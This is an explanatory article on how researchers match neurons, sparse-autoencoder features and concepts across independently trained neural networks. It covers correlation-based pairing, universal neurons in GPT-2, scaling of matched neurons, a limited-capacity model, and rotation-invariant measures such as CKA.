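# Matching neurons, sparse features and concepts across independently trained neural networks: what each match can establish

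## Units, matches and the claims made about them

Matching across neural networks means pairing a part of one network with a part of another, separately trained network and treating the two as counterparts. Interest in such pairs comes from the observation that networks that start from different random weights often perform almost identically after training. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, and all four classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly. Such similar scores don't show whether the networks also work alike internally. If they do, a researcher who has worked out one network has learned something about the rest; otherwise, the researcher has to start again with each new network.

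Any claim of this sort needs a unit, and researchers have used three: neurons, sparse features and concepts.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

For each input (an image, say, or a token, the word fragment that a language model reads) every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, the layer's activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, taken after the nonlinearity, a simple function that the layer applies to each coordinate separately. The common nonlinearity ReLU, for instance, turns negative values into zero. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a neuron here means one channel, that is, one filter at all its positions. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, neurons sit in the feed-forward layers, which compute

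$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector and $\sigma$ the nonlinearity. Neuron $j$ is the $j$-th coordinate of $\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in})$. As Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) note in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, its incoming weights determine which inputs activate it and its outgoing weights determine what it does to the rest of the network.

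A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case with all the weight on that neuron. Single neurons would be the natural unit of comparison if each had one meaning, but many have several. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a language-model neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one thing monosemantic.

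The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1, and in the next layer they found the same car feature spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can still separate them, and the network needs fewer neurons. Many features can fit this way because, although a space of $n$ dimensions can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

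In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Sharing dimensions in this way causes interference, since one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours.

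It is not settled how much superposition occurs in large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still treats superposition in these models as a hypothesis. It cites work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along overlapping directions, somebody has to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from that list:

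$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the network's activation space, one column of the decoder's weight matrix. A latent is one learned unit of the autoencoder, with its activation value $z_i$ and its direction $d_i$. The full set of directions is the dictionary. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

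The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss. The right-hand term sums the sizes of the latent values, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Without a further constraint, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by making every $z_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long, so designers usually fix the directions at length one. The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active, which newer sparsity rules avoid. Top-k autoencoders keep the $k$ largest values and zero the rest, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent and zero any value below it.

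In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features.

The word "feature" in that sentence relies on an unstated inference. A latent is part of the autoencoder, and a sparse feature is what researchers take the latent to represent in the network under study. That inference can be wrong, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or may have no causal part in what the network does.

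### What fixes each unit

A network's architecture determines which directions in its activation space are neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions, and Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for axes of this kind. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, has no neurons in this sense, because one could transform its coordinates with any invertible matrix, reverse the change in the neighbouring weights, and have the same model.

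Latents depend on the training of an autoencoder as well as the training of the network. Researchers choose the autoencoder's number of latents, sparsity rule and random initialization, and two autoencoders trained on the same network may learn different dictionaries. A match between latents of two networks, each with its own autoencoder, therefore depends on four training runs, two for the networks and two for the autoencoders.

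Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise as the same across instances. Their example is the word "bank", where the context decides whether the concept present is the financial institution or the edge of a river, but each concept stays the same from text to text. A concept doesn't need an everyday name, but a person or a labelling model has to judge which instances are the same, because neither the weights nor the activations contain a list of concepts.

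Using "feature" loosely can decide in advance whether features match across networks. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the last in mind and acknowledged that it is slightly circular. This matters for matching because, if features are by definition what large networks reliably learn, then the finding that they recur across large networks is partly true by definition.

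### Pairing units by correlation

Neuron 17 of one network has no special relation to neuron 17 of another. Suppose a permutation matrix $P$ shuffles the neurons of a layer and the outgoing weights move along with them. Then

$$W_{out}P^{\top}\,\sigma(PW_{in}x + Pb_{in}) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b_{in})$$

because $\sigma$ treats every coordinate alike. The shuffled network computes exactly the same function. The first layer of the classifiers that Li and colleagues trained has 96 channels, which gives about $10^{150}$ equivalent orderings, and random starting weights favour none of them. Latents have the same problem. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, call it the permutation issue, and had to pair latents before they could compare anything else.

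Comparing directions does not avoid this problem, because the directions of two networks lie in different spaces, sometimes with different numbers of dimensions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes the hopeful case, in which two networks have representations $f = Az$ and $f' = A'z$. They share the feature values $z$, but each has its own matrix of directions, $A$ or $A'$. Features should then be compared by their values on shared inputs.

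The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. Feed the same inputs to both networks, record unit $i$ of the first as $a_i$ and unit $j$ of the second as $b_j$, and compute

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a_i - \mu_i)(b_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ here the mean and standard deviation of each unit over those inputs. The result runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the units' overall scale, which is arbitrary anyway. "The same inputs" has to hold position by position, and for that reason Lan and colleagues compared only language models that cut text into the same tokens.

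A middling correlation is hard to interpret when neurons are polysemantic. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) models each of two matched neurons, in an idealised setting, as a shared signal of variance 1 plus interference from other features that is specific to its network. If the interference terms have variances $v$ and $v'$ and are uncorrelated with the signal and with each other, the correlation between the neurons is $1/\sqrt{(1+v)(1+v')}$. Two neurons that carry the same feature therefore correlate at only 0.5 if each has as much interference as signal.

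Once every correlation is in a table, one still has to choose the pairs. Take three units from each network, with made-up values:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Best-match pairing matches each A unit with the B unit that correlates with it most. A1 and A2 are both matched with B1, and A3 with B2, for a total correlation of 2.55. One-to-one matching uses each B unit at most once and selects the assignment with the highest total correlation. Here it matches A1 with B1, A2 with B3, and A3 with B2, for a total of 1.85. A2 and B3 have a correlation of only 0.10, which is almost no evidence that the two units correspond. They are matched because every A unit must have a partner.

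Li and colleagues suspected this problem in their own results. One network might have six face filters and another five, so the sixth would be paired with an almost unrelated filter. Best-match pairing avoids this, but it hides the difference in number, and its results depend on which network the search starts from. In the table, no B unit has A2 as its best match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compromises by setting a minimum correlation (0.5 to 0.8) and finding the largest possible set of one-to-one pairs above it. With a minimum of 0.5, this method finds two pairs in the table and leaves one unit on each side unmatched.

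### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose two units from different networks are matched with a correlation of 0.8. The weakest claim is an activation match, which means that the two units are correlated on the chosen inputs. A shared description is a stronger claim, which means that one verbal description predicts when each unit fires. A shared causal role is stronger still, and means that removing or changing either unit has the same effect on its own network's later computation and output. Establishing a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

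Olah and colleagues gave the standard example of units whose activations match but whose descriptions differ. A detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. In a photo collection where most of the fur is on dogs, the two fire together. A picture of a fur coat would distinguish them, but the collection may not contain one. Correlated units can also differ in their measured activations. At a correlation of 0.8, a straight-line prediction of one unit from the other misses 36% of the variance, and at 0.5 it misses 75%.

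The step from description to causal role also fails, because a neuron's activations depend on its incoming weights, while its direct effect depends on its outgoing weights. Suppose two neurons receive identical inputs through identical incoming weights but have opposite outgoing weights. Their correlation is exactly 1 and any description that fits one fits the other, yet their direct effects are opposite. Correlating activations therefore can't show which effect a neuron has. Gurnee and colleagues found late-layer neurons that raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens and others that lower it (one suppresses the integers between 1700 and 2050, in effect years).

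Testing whether a unit has a causal role requires an intervention, typically setting the unit to zero and measuring what changes. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) matches features one to one between models by their activations on 13,383 short segments of the television series *Friends*, and uses a separate ablation, which removes the matched features, to test whether they matter. Ablation also gives some evidence about activations. Zeroing a neuron changes the output only on inputs where the neuron was active, so two units whose removal has the same effect on each of many inputs must also fire on much the same inputs.

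### Universality, strong and weak

Most of the present debate goes back to a claim in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit here is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues called this claim universality and offered it as deliberate speculation, though the idea was older, as the work of Li and colleagues shows. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, appeared in several image classifiers, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They wanted research to show first that the very same features form in many models, "and not just correlated ones", and then that the same weights connect them. This is much more than an activation match.

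*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality claim. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The paper tests both on small networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as adding hours on a clock face. All the networks used the same algorithm, which turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer off the product. But a group's elements can be written as matrices in several basic ways, and the networks differed from one random start to the next in which ways they learned, how many, and in what order. In the most closely studied network, trained on the 120 orderings of five objects,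 two of these ways accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the outputs.

Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong form. Two such networks could run the same algorithm with almost no matching neurons, so a failure to match neurons would not show that their algorithms differ.

Even that verdict depends on the level of description. Other researchers reported that networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) learn entirely different circuits from the same data, which seemed to refute the weak form as well. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that these networks share one geometry if their learned embeddings meet certain conditions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise fits a single formula to circuits that look different, and objects that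 the meaning of "similar" in such claims "has often gone unstated". *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) observes that studies for and against universality in the wider literature also differ drastically in what they count as equivalent.

Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. They find less support for the strong form, and most of it comes from similarity scores that recent studies have shown to be fragile. They also define the strong form a little differently from Chughtai and colleagues, as convergence of internal representations towards a shared canonical form. Two networks could meet that definition without any matching neurons. Under Chughtai and colleagues' stricter definition, nearly every feature in one network should have a partner in the other. The weak form does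 not predict any particular pair, so a failed search for partners is not evidence against it.

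## Matching neurons one to one

Neurons are the easiest units to check for the partners that strong universality predicts. The architecture fixes them before training, so a researcher needs no autoencoder and only has to run both networks on the same inputs and record the activations. The researcher still has to choose the inputs, the similarity measure, the pairing rule and the minimum correlation that counts as a match, but these choices don't change the units.

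### Why the neuron axes are special

A network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes differ from other directions in activation space. Reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes, but rotating the layer's activation space generally does.

In a layer with two neurons, ReLU turns the incoming vector (1, −1) into (1, 0) by setting the negative coordinate to zero. If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged because neither coordinate is negative. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so applying ReLU along rotated axes is a different operation from applying it along the original ones. Researchers call axes with this kind of special status a privileged basis.

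This argument concerns what the layer computes, so it doesn't show that features lie along the axes. Training could still spread every feature over hundreds of neurons, in a mixture that depends on the random start. Matching neurons is one way to find out. Two networks are unlikely to arrive at the same arbitrary mixture, so if the same neurons keep appearing after different random starts, training probably tends to line up some features with the axes.

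### Channels in image classifiers

Li and colleagues trained four classifiers closely modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers. They ran the networks on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They correlated each channel of one network with every channel in the same layer of another, over all images and all positions within each image.

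In the first layer, the correlations of the best matches ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Near the top of this range, best-match and one-to-one pairing mostly gave the same partners, so these channels have counterparts of their own. Where the two rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse, as one would expect when, for example, one network has six face filters and the other has five.

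Good matches were much rarer in the deeper layers. For one pair of networks, the shares of channels whose best match did not exceed 0.5 were as follows:

| Convolutional layer | Channels | No match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Correlation measures only linear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. This supports the good matches but is weaker evidence about units that had no good match.

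A channel without a partner might carry information that the other network never learned, or the other network might spread that information over several channels. To test for the second possibility, Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicts each channel of one network from a weighted sum of the other's channels. They used LASSO, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. The match is one-to-one if each channel needs only one nonzero weight, and the information is spread across the layer if each needs hundreds.

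In the first layer, the prediction error was 0.170 without the penalty and 0.172 with a moderate one, even though the penalty drove most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, the error rose only from 0.372 to 0.392. At the settings that Li and colleagues judged the best compromise, the map used on average 4.7 channels to predict a channel in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that these layers hold some information in single channels that different networks relearn and some in small groups of channels.

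A small group of channels can match a feature that no single channel matches well. Suppose one network has a channel that carries a feature cleanly, while the other spreads the feature over four channels, each with interference that has three times the variance of the signal. Each of the four correlates with the clean channel at $1/\sqrt{1+3} = 0.5$. If the interference is independent across channels, averaging the four cuts its variance to a quarter, and the average correlates with the clean channel at $1/\sqrt{1+0.75} \approx 0.76$.

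The experiment was inconclusive for the deeper layers. The map predicted poorly there even without a penalty, with errors of 0.43 to 0.48, compared with 0.48 to 0.50 under the heaviest penalty. Li and colleagues did not know why. The representations may differ, or training may have failed to find a good map.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues later looked for matching neurons in language models. They compared models with the same architecture and training data that differed only in their random seed, which gave neurons the best chance of matching. They used five retrained copies each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, two sizes of an OpenAI language model from 2019, and ran them on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each neuron of copy $a$, they looked for the most correlated neuron in any layer of each of the other four copies.

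With tens of thousands of candidates, the highest correlation may look impressive even when the neuron has no real counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared it with a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which amounts roughly to a random rotation, and searched again among the new coordinates. These carry the same information as the neurons, but each one mixes all the neurons of its layer. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two results, averaged over the other models:

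$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{a,m}\Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ the correlation with a neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a rotated coordinate. If a neuron's correlations with its best-matching neurons average 0.75 and those with its best-matching rotated coordinates average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. If neuron axes were no different from other axes, a random set of axes would match about as well and the excess would be close to zero. The baseline tests whether neurons match better than other directions in the same layer. It does not simulate two networks with nothing in common, because both networks still process the same text.

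Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and acknowledged that no principled threshold exists. By this standard, 1.23% of the neurons in GPT2-medium were universal, 1.26% in Pythia-160M (a small open language model) and 4.16% in GPT2-small. The paper also gives a count for GPT2-medium of 1,253 neurons out of 98,304, which is 1.27% rather than 1.23%.

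The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on five copies of GPT2-small, using 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 2.41% passed 0.6. At 0.5, the share had grown from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal later. The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the 4.16% from the earlier search, partly because the researchers scored each pair of GPT2-small models separately, so a neuron could qualify against one model and fail against another.

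Universal neurons also fire differently from other neurons. They are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to one particular thing. The inputs to other neurons, before the nonlinearity, typically follow a rough bell curve. Although the search covered all layers, a universal neuron's best match in the other model is usually at a similar depth.

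To find out what universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a label explains, such as "this token contains a digit". The most common were unigram neurons, which fire on one particular word or word fragment and are mostly in the first two layers. Some of these respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The researchers found such universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Other neurons depend on the previous token (one fires after a comma) or on the position in the text, regardless of the words. Others respond to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada or Japan.

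The few neurons that recur are often interpretable, but Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentages as evidence against individual neurons as the right unit for analysing most of what a network does. The networks differed only in random seed, which is about the smallest difference possible between two training runs, so the conditions favoured finding matches.

### Rosetta Neurons and model size

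The share of universal neurons was more than three times as high in GPT2-small as in GPT2-medium, so such neurons may become rarer as models grow. Size can't be the only cause, because Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT2-small but has a lower share. Gurnee and colleagues left the question open, since settling it would have required larger models trained from several seeds.

One way around this is to match neurons between existing models with different architectures. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues did this for eight vision models, including a classifier, a model trained on images with captions, and several image generators. They had a generator produce 1,600 images, showed them to another model, and kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the five neurons most correlated with the other. They called the matched neurons Rosetta Neurons. A typical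 search yielded around 50 shared concepts, such as the outline of an object or the colour red.

Three years later, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* applied a stricter version of this rule to much larger models. The stricter rule keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match, making them mutual nearest neighbours. In the previous section's table of made-up correlations, it would pair A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, and leave A2 and B3 unmatched. It needs no threshold, so a pair can qualify with a modest correlation.

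The study compares models of about the same size from different families. The language models come from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families and range from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They process about 10 million tokens from the Pile. Because different models split text into different tokens, the study averages each model's activations between the token boundaries that both models share. The vision models range from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. In each vision comparison, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) produces 50,000 images for the other model to process. A separate check with two non-generative models found about 93% as many matches on generated images as on real photographs, and the two sets of matches had an overlap of roughly 0.8.

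The number of matches follows a power law,

$$|R| = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

where $|R|$ is the number of matched pairs, $x$ the average number of neurons in the two models and $c$ a constant for the pair of families. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision, and the fits were very close, with $R^2$ around 0.99. Some of the curves rest on only three pairs of models, though, and three points are easy to fit. The curve for Pythia and OPT, with six pairs, is better evidence. The trend also held when the researchers counted only neurons that matched across three families.

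An exponent below 1 means that larger models have more matched neurons, but a smaller fraction of their neurons match. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has $10^{0.6} \approx 4$ times as many matches, so the matched fraction falls to about 0.4 of its former value. For example, if a network with 100,000 neurons had 2,000 matches (2%), one with a million neurons would have about 8,000 (0.8%). Over the full range of language models, from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the same exponent implies that the number of matches increases roughly tenfold and the matched fraction falls to about a fifth.

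A larger model also offers more candidates for a match, so the researchers checked whether the procedure alone could produce the trend. Untrained networks with random weights had few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. The researchers then shuffled the input positions of one trained model before computing the correlations. Each neuron kept its usual distribution of values, but the procedure now compared activations from unrelated positions. The number of matches fell to roughly 20 to 100, again with no clear trend. The growth in matches therefore depends on trained networks responding to the same inputs.

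The power law may also depend on how the networks were trained. The vision model DINOv2 followed it, but in its successor, DINOv3, the number of matches did not rise steadily with size. DINOv3's training adds constraints that push its intermediate representations to resemble those from earlier in training. The researchers suspect that these constraints change how features are arranged across neurons, but they did not test this.

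### Growing selectivity

In the same models, the matched neurons were more selective in larger models than in smaller ones. For language models, the researchers compared each neuron's outgoing weights with the direction the model associates with each token in its vocabulary, to measure whether the neuron's effect was concentrated on a few tokens or spread over many. On average, concentration increased with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the others. This measure uses outgoing weights, while the matching uses activations, so the two are at least partly independent.

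For the vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As model size increased, the share of neurons that passed rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron with 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. That may be accurate enough to detect a trend, but the absolute percentages are less reliable.

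In larger Pythia models, more of the text that most strongly activated matched neurons was code or mathematics, although all Pythia models had the same training data. One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B responded to JavaScript. The researchers used it to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection covering six programming languages, and it found nearly all of them, with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, which had also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09, little better than the 0.06 of a random selection. This comparison covers only one matched neuron and one unmatched neuron.

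### A model of limited capacity

To explain both the power law and the growing selectivity, the study treats neurons as a scarce resource that features compete for.

A network has $N$ neurons and more than $N$ features to represent. A feature's importance is how much it helps to reduce the network's errors, and the feature ranked $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Its isolation score $s_r$ is calculated at the neuron that carries it most cleanly, as the variance that comes from the feature divided by the variance that comes from everything else. A score of 4 means that 80% of the neuron's variance comes from that feature.

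The network then distributes isolation over its features so as to

$$\text{maximise}\;\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, so that raising a score from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from 1 to 3. The limit grows in proportion to $N$ because the total variance of a layer's activations does, at least in networks that keep activations on a normal scale.

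At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, since otherwise moving some from one feature to another would help. The value of a little more is $w_r/(1+s_r)$. Setting this to the same constant for all these features gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad\text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad\text{for } r \ge r_0$$

Here $r_0$ is the rank beyond which no feature has a neuron even partly to itself. Beyond it, the network still represents less important features, but only in superposition. The scores add up to a total isolation proportional to $r_0^{\beta}$. Since this total is also proportional to $N$, $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

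To connect isolation with matching, the study uses its formula for two neurons that share a signal but not their interference. If both networks rank the features alike and both neurons have the score $s$, each has an interference variance of $1/s$, and their correlation is $s/(1+s)$. A feature therefore produces a detectable match when its score is above some threshold. The number of such features is a fixed fraction of $r_0$, so it also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, with an exponent below 1 because $\beta$ is greater than 1. An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.67.

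For an example with round numbers, let $\beta = 2$ and compare a network where $r_0 = 100$ with one where $r_0 = 200$, which requires about four times as many neurons. Each correlation is between two networks of the same size.

| Rank of feature | Isolation, smaller network | Correlation | Isolation, larger network | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 0.99 | 399 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.94 |
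| 90 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 3.9 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

If a match requires a correlation of 0.5, the smaller networks match on about the first 70 features, and the larger ones, which have four times as many neurons, match on about the first 140. The features that already matched in the smaller networks also become cleaner in the larger ones, which is the growing selectivity the study found.

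The exponent is weak evidence for the model, because nobody measured $\beta$ independently and any exponent below 1 corresponds to some value of it. Simulations also reproduced the predicted exponents, but the simulated networks had the predicted isolation scores built in. The simulations therefore confirm that mutual nearest neighbours can recover such a pattern, but they don't show whether real networks have it. The prediction about selectivity is a better test because it could easily have been wrong, although pairing neurons by correlation tends to pick out clean neurons anyway. The model also assumes that separately trained networks share a ranked list of features, so its success can't show that they do.

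### Matched and unmatched neurons

A high correlation between two neurons is good evidence that both respond mainly to the same signal, at least on the inputs the researcher chose. In the capacity model, the correlation between two equally clean neurons equals the share of each neuron's variance that comes from the common signal. At a correlation of 0.8, a fifth of the variance comes from something else, and at 0.5, half of it does. Nobody adjusted either network's axes to fit the other's, so the alignment can't be a product of fitting, as it could be with a trained map, but it is still only a match between activations.

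A missing match is much harder to interpret, partly because the pairing rule is sometimes responsible. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among the universal neurons of a single model, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. If two networks have different numbers of duplicates, mutual nearest-neighbour matching leaves the extra neurons unmatched, even though both networks have the feature. The duplicates rarely had identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues thought that the duplicates might share common features but represent different rare ones, or that the network might average several noisy detectors of the same thing.

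The choice of threshold can also change the share of neurons counted as universal. When Nandan and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, that share roughly doubled, though the networks were the same.

Most importantly, two networks can both represent a feature even if no single neuron in either network carries it cleanly. In the example above, both of the smaller networks represent the feature of rank 90, but its best pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.19, far below any threshold that these studies used. In networks four times the size, the same feature would match at 0.80. A failed search for a matching neuron therefore shows only that no single neuron in the other network carries the feature cleanly enough. The feature may still be spread across many neurons, and finding it then requires comparing whole groups or layers.

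## Shared spaces without matching neurons

Two layers can carry exactly the same information even though no neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. The smallest example needs two neurons per layer. Suppose the neurons of network A carry two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, which are independent and have variance 1. Network B carries the same features, but each of its neurons mixes them:

$$b_1 = \frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2}$$

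The correlations between the neurons are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $f_2$ | 0.71 | −0.71 |

No neuron finds a partner better than 0.71. Yet $f_1 = (b_1+b_2)/\sqrt2$ and $f_2 = (b_1-b_2)/\sqrt2$, so a linear map recovers A's neurons from B's without any error. The next layer of B can apply this map through its own weights, and can therefore compute anything that the next layer of A computes. (After a ReLU, $b_2$ could not be negative, but if the features are bounded, adding a constant to it solves this without changing any correlation.)

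A researcher who accepted every correlation above 0.5 would match $f_1$ with $b_2$ and $f_2$ with $b_1$, although each feature accounts for only half the variance of each neuron in B. If one ignores signs, a neuron's best correlation is at least 0.71 under any rotation of a two-neuron layer, so this threshold could never reject a match here. In larger layers, neurons can mix more features. A neuron that combines $n$ independent features equally has a correlation of $1/\sqrt n$ with each, which is 0.5 for four features and 0.1 for a hundred. A correlation above 0.5 thus rules out an equal mixture of four or more features, but not of two or three. The rotated baseline that Gurnee and colleagues subtracted helps guard against mistaking such mixtures for matching neurons.

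### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers who expect such mixtures often compare whole layers, using measures that ignore rotation. The most popular is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. To compute it, run both networks on the same $N$ inputs, record the activations in two matrices $R$ and $R'$ with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract the mean from each column. The linear version of CKA is

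$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Apart from a factor of $N$, the entries of $R'^{\top}R$ are the covariances between the neurons of one network and those of the other. The numerator adds up their squares, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

In the example, all four covariances have magnitude 0.71, so their squares add up to 2. The denominator is $\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2 = 2$, so CKA is 1. If B's neurons were identical to A's, the covariances would be 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their squares would also add up to 2, and CKA would again be 1.

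The same holds for any rotation. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activation space, and replace $R'$ with $R'Q$. Multiplying by $Q$ or $Q^{\top}$ does not change the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so

$$\|(R'Q)^{\top}R\|_F = \|Q^{\top}R'^{\top}R\|_F = \|R'^{\top}R\|_F, \qquad \|Q^{\top}R'^{\top}R'Q\|_F = \|R'^{\top}R'\|_F$$

and CKA stays the same. Even a perfect score therefore gives no reason to pair any neuron of one network with any neuron of the other.

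Networks can also have a CKA score only slightly below 1 when some of their features aren't shared. Suppose each network has two neurons. The first carries a shared feature with variance 9, and the second carries a feature with variance 1 that the other network lacks. CKA is then $81/82 \approx 0.99$, although half of each network's features are missing from the other. *Representation biases* (2025) similarly warns that the brains of different people or animals might have high representational alignment while sharing only some features.

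A few dimensions can account for much of a similarity score. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different architectures, tasks and training data, and found a set that the networks share. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human brain activity.

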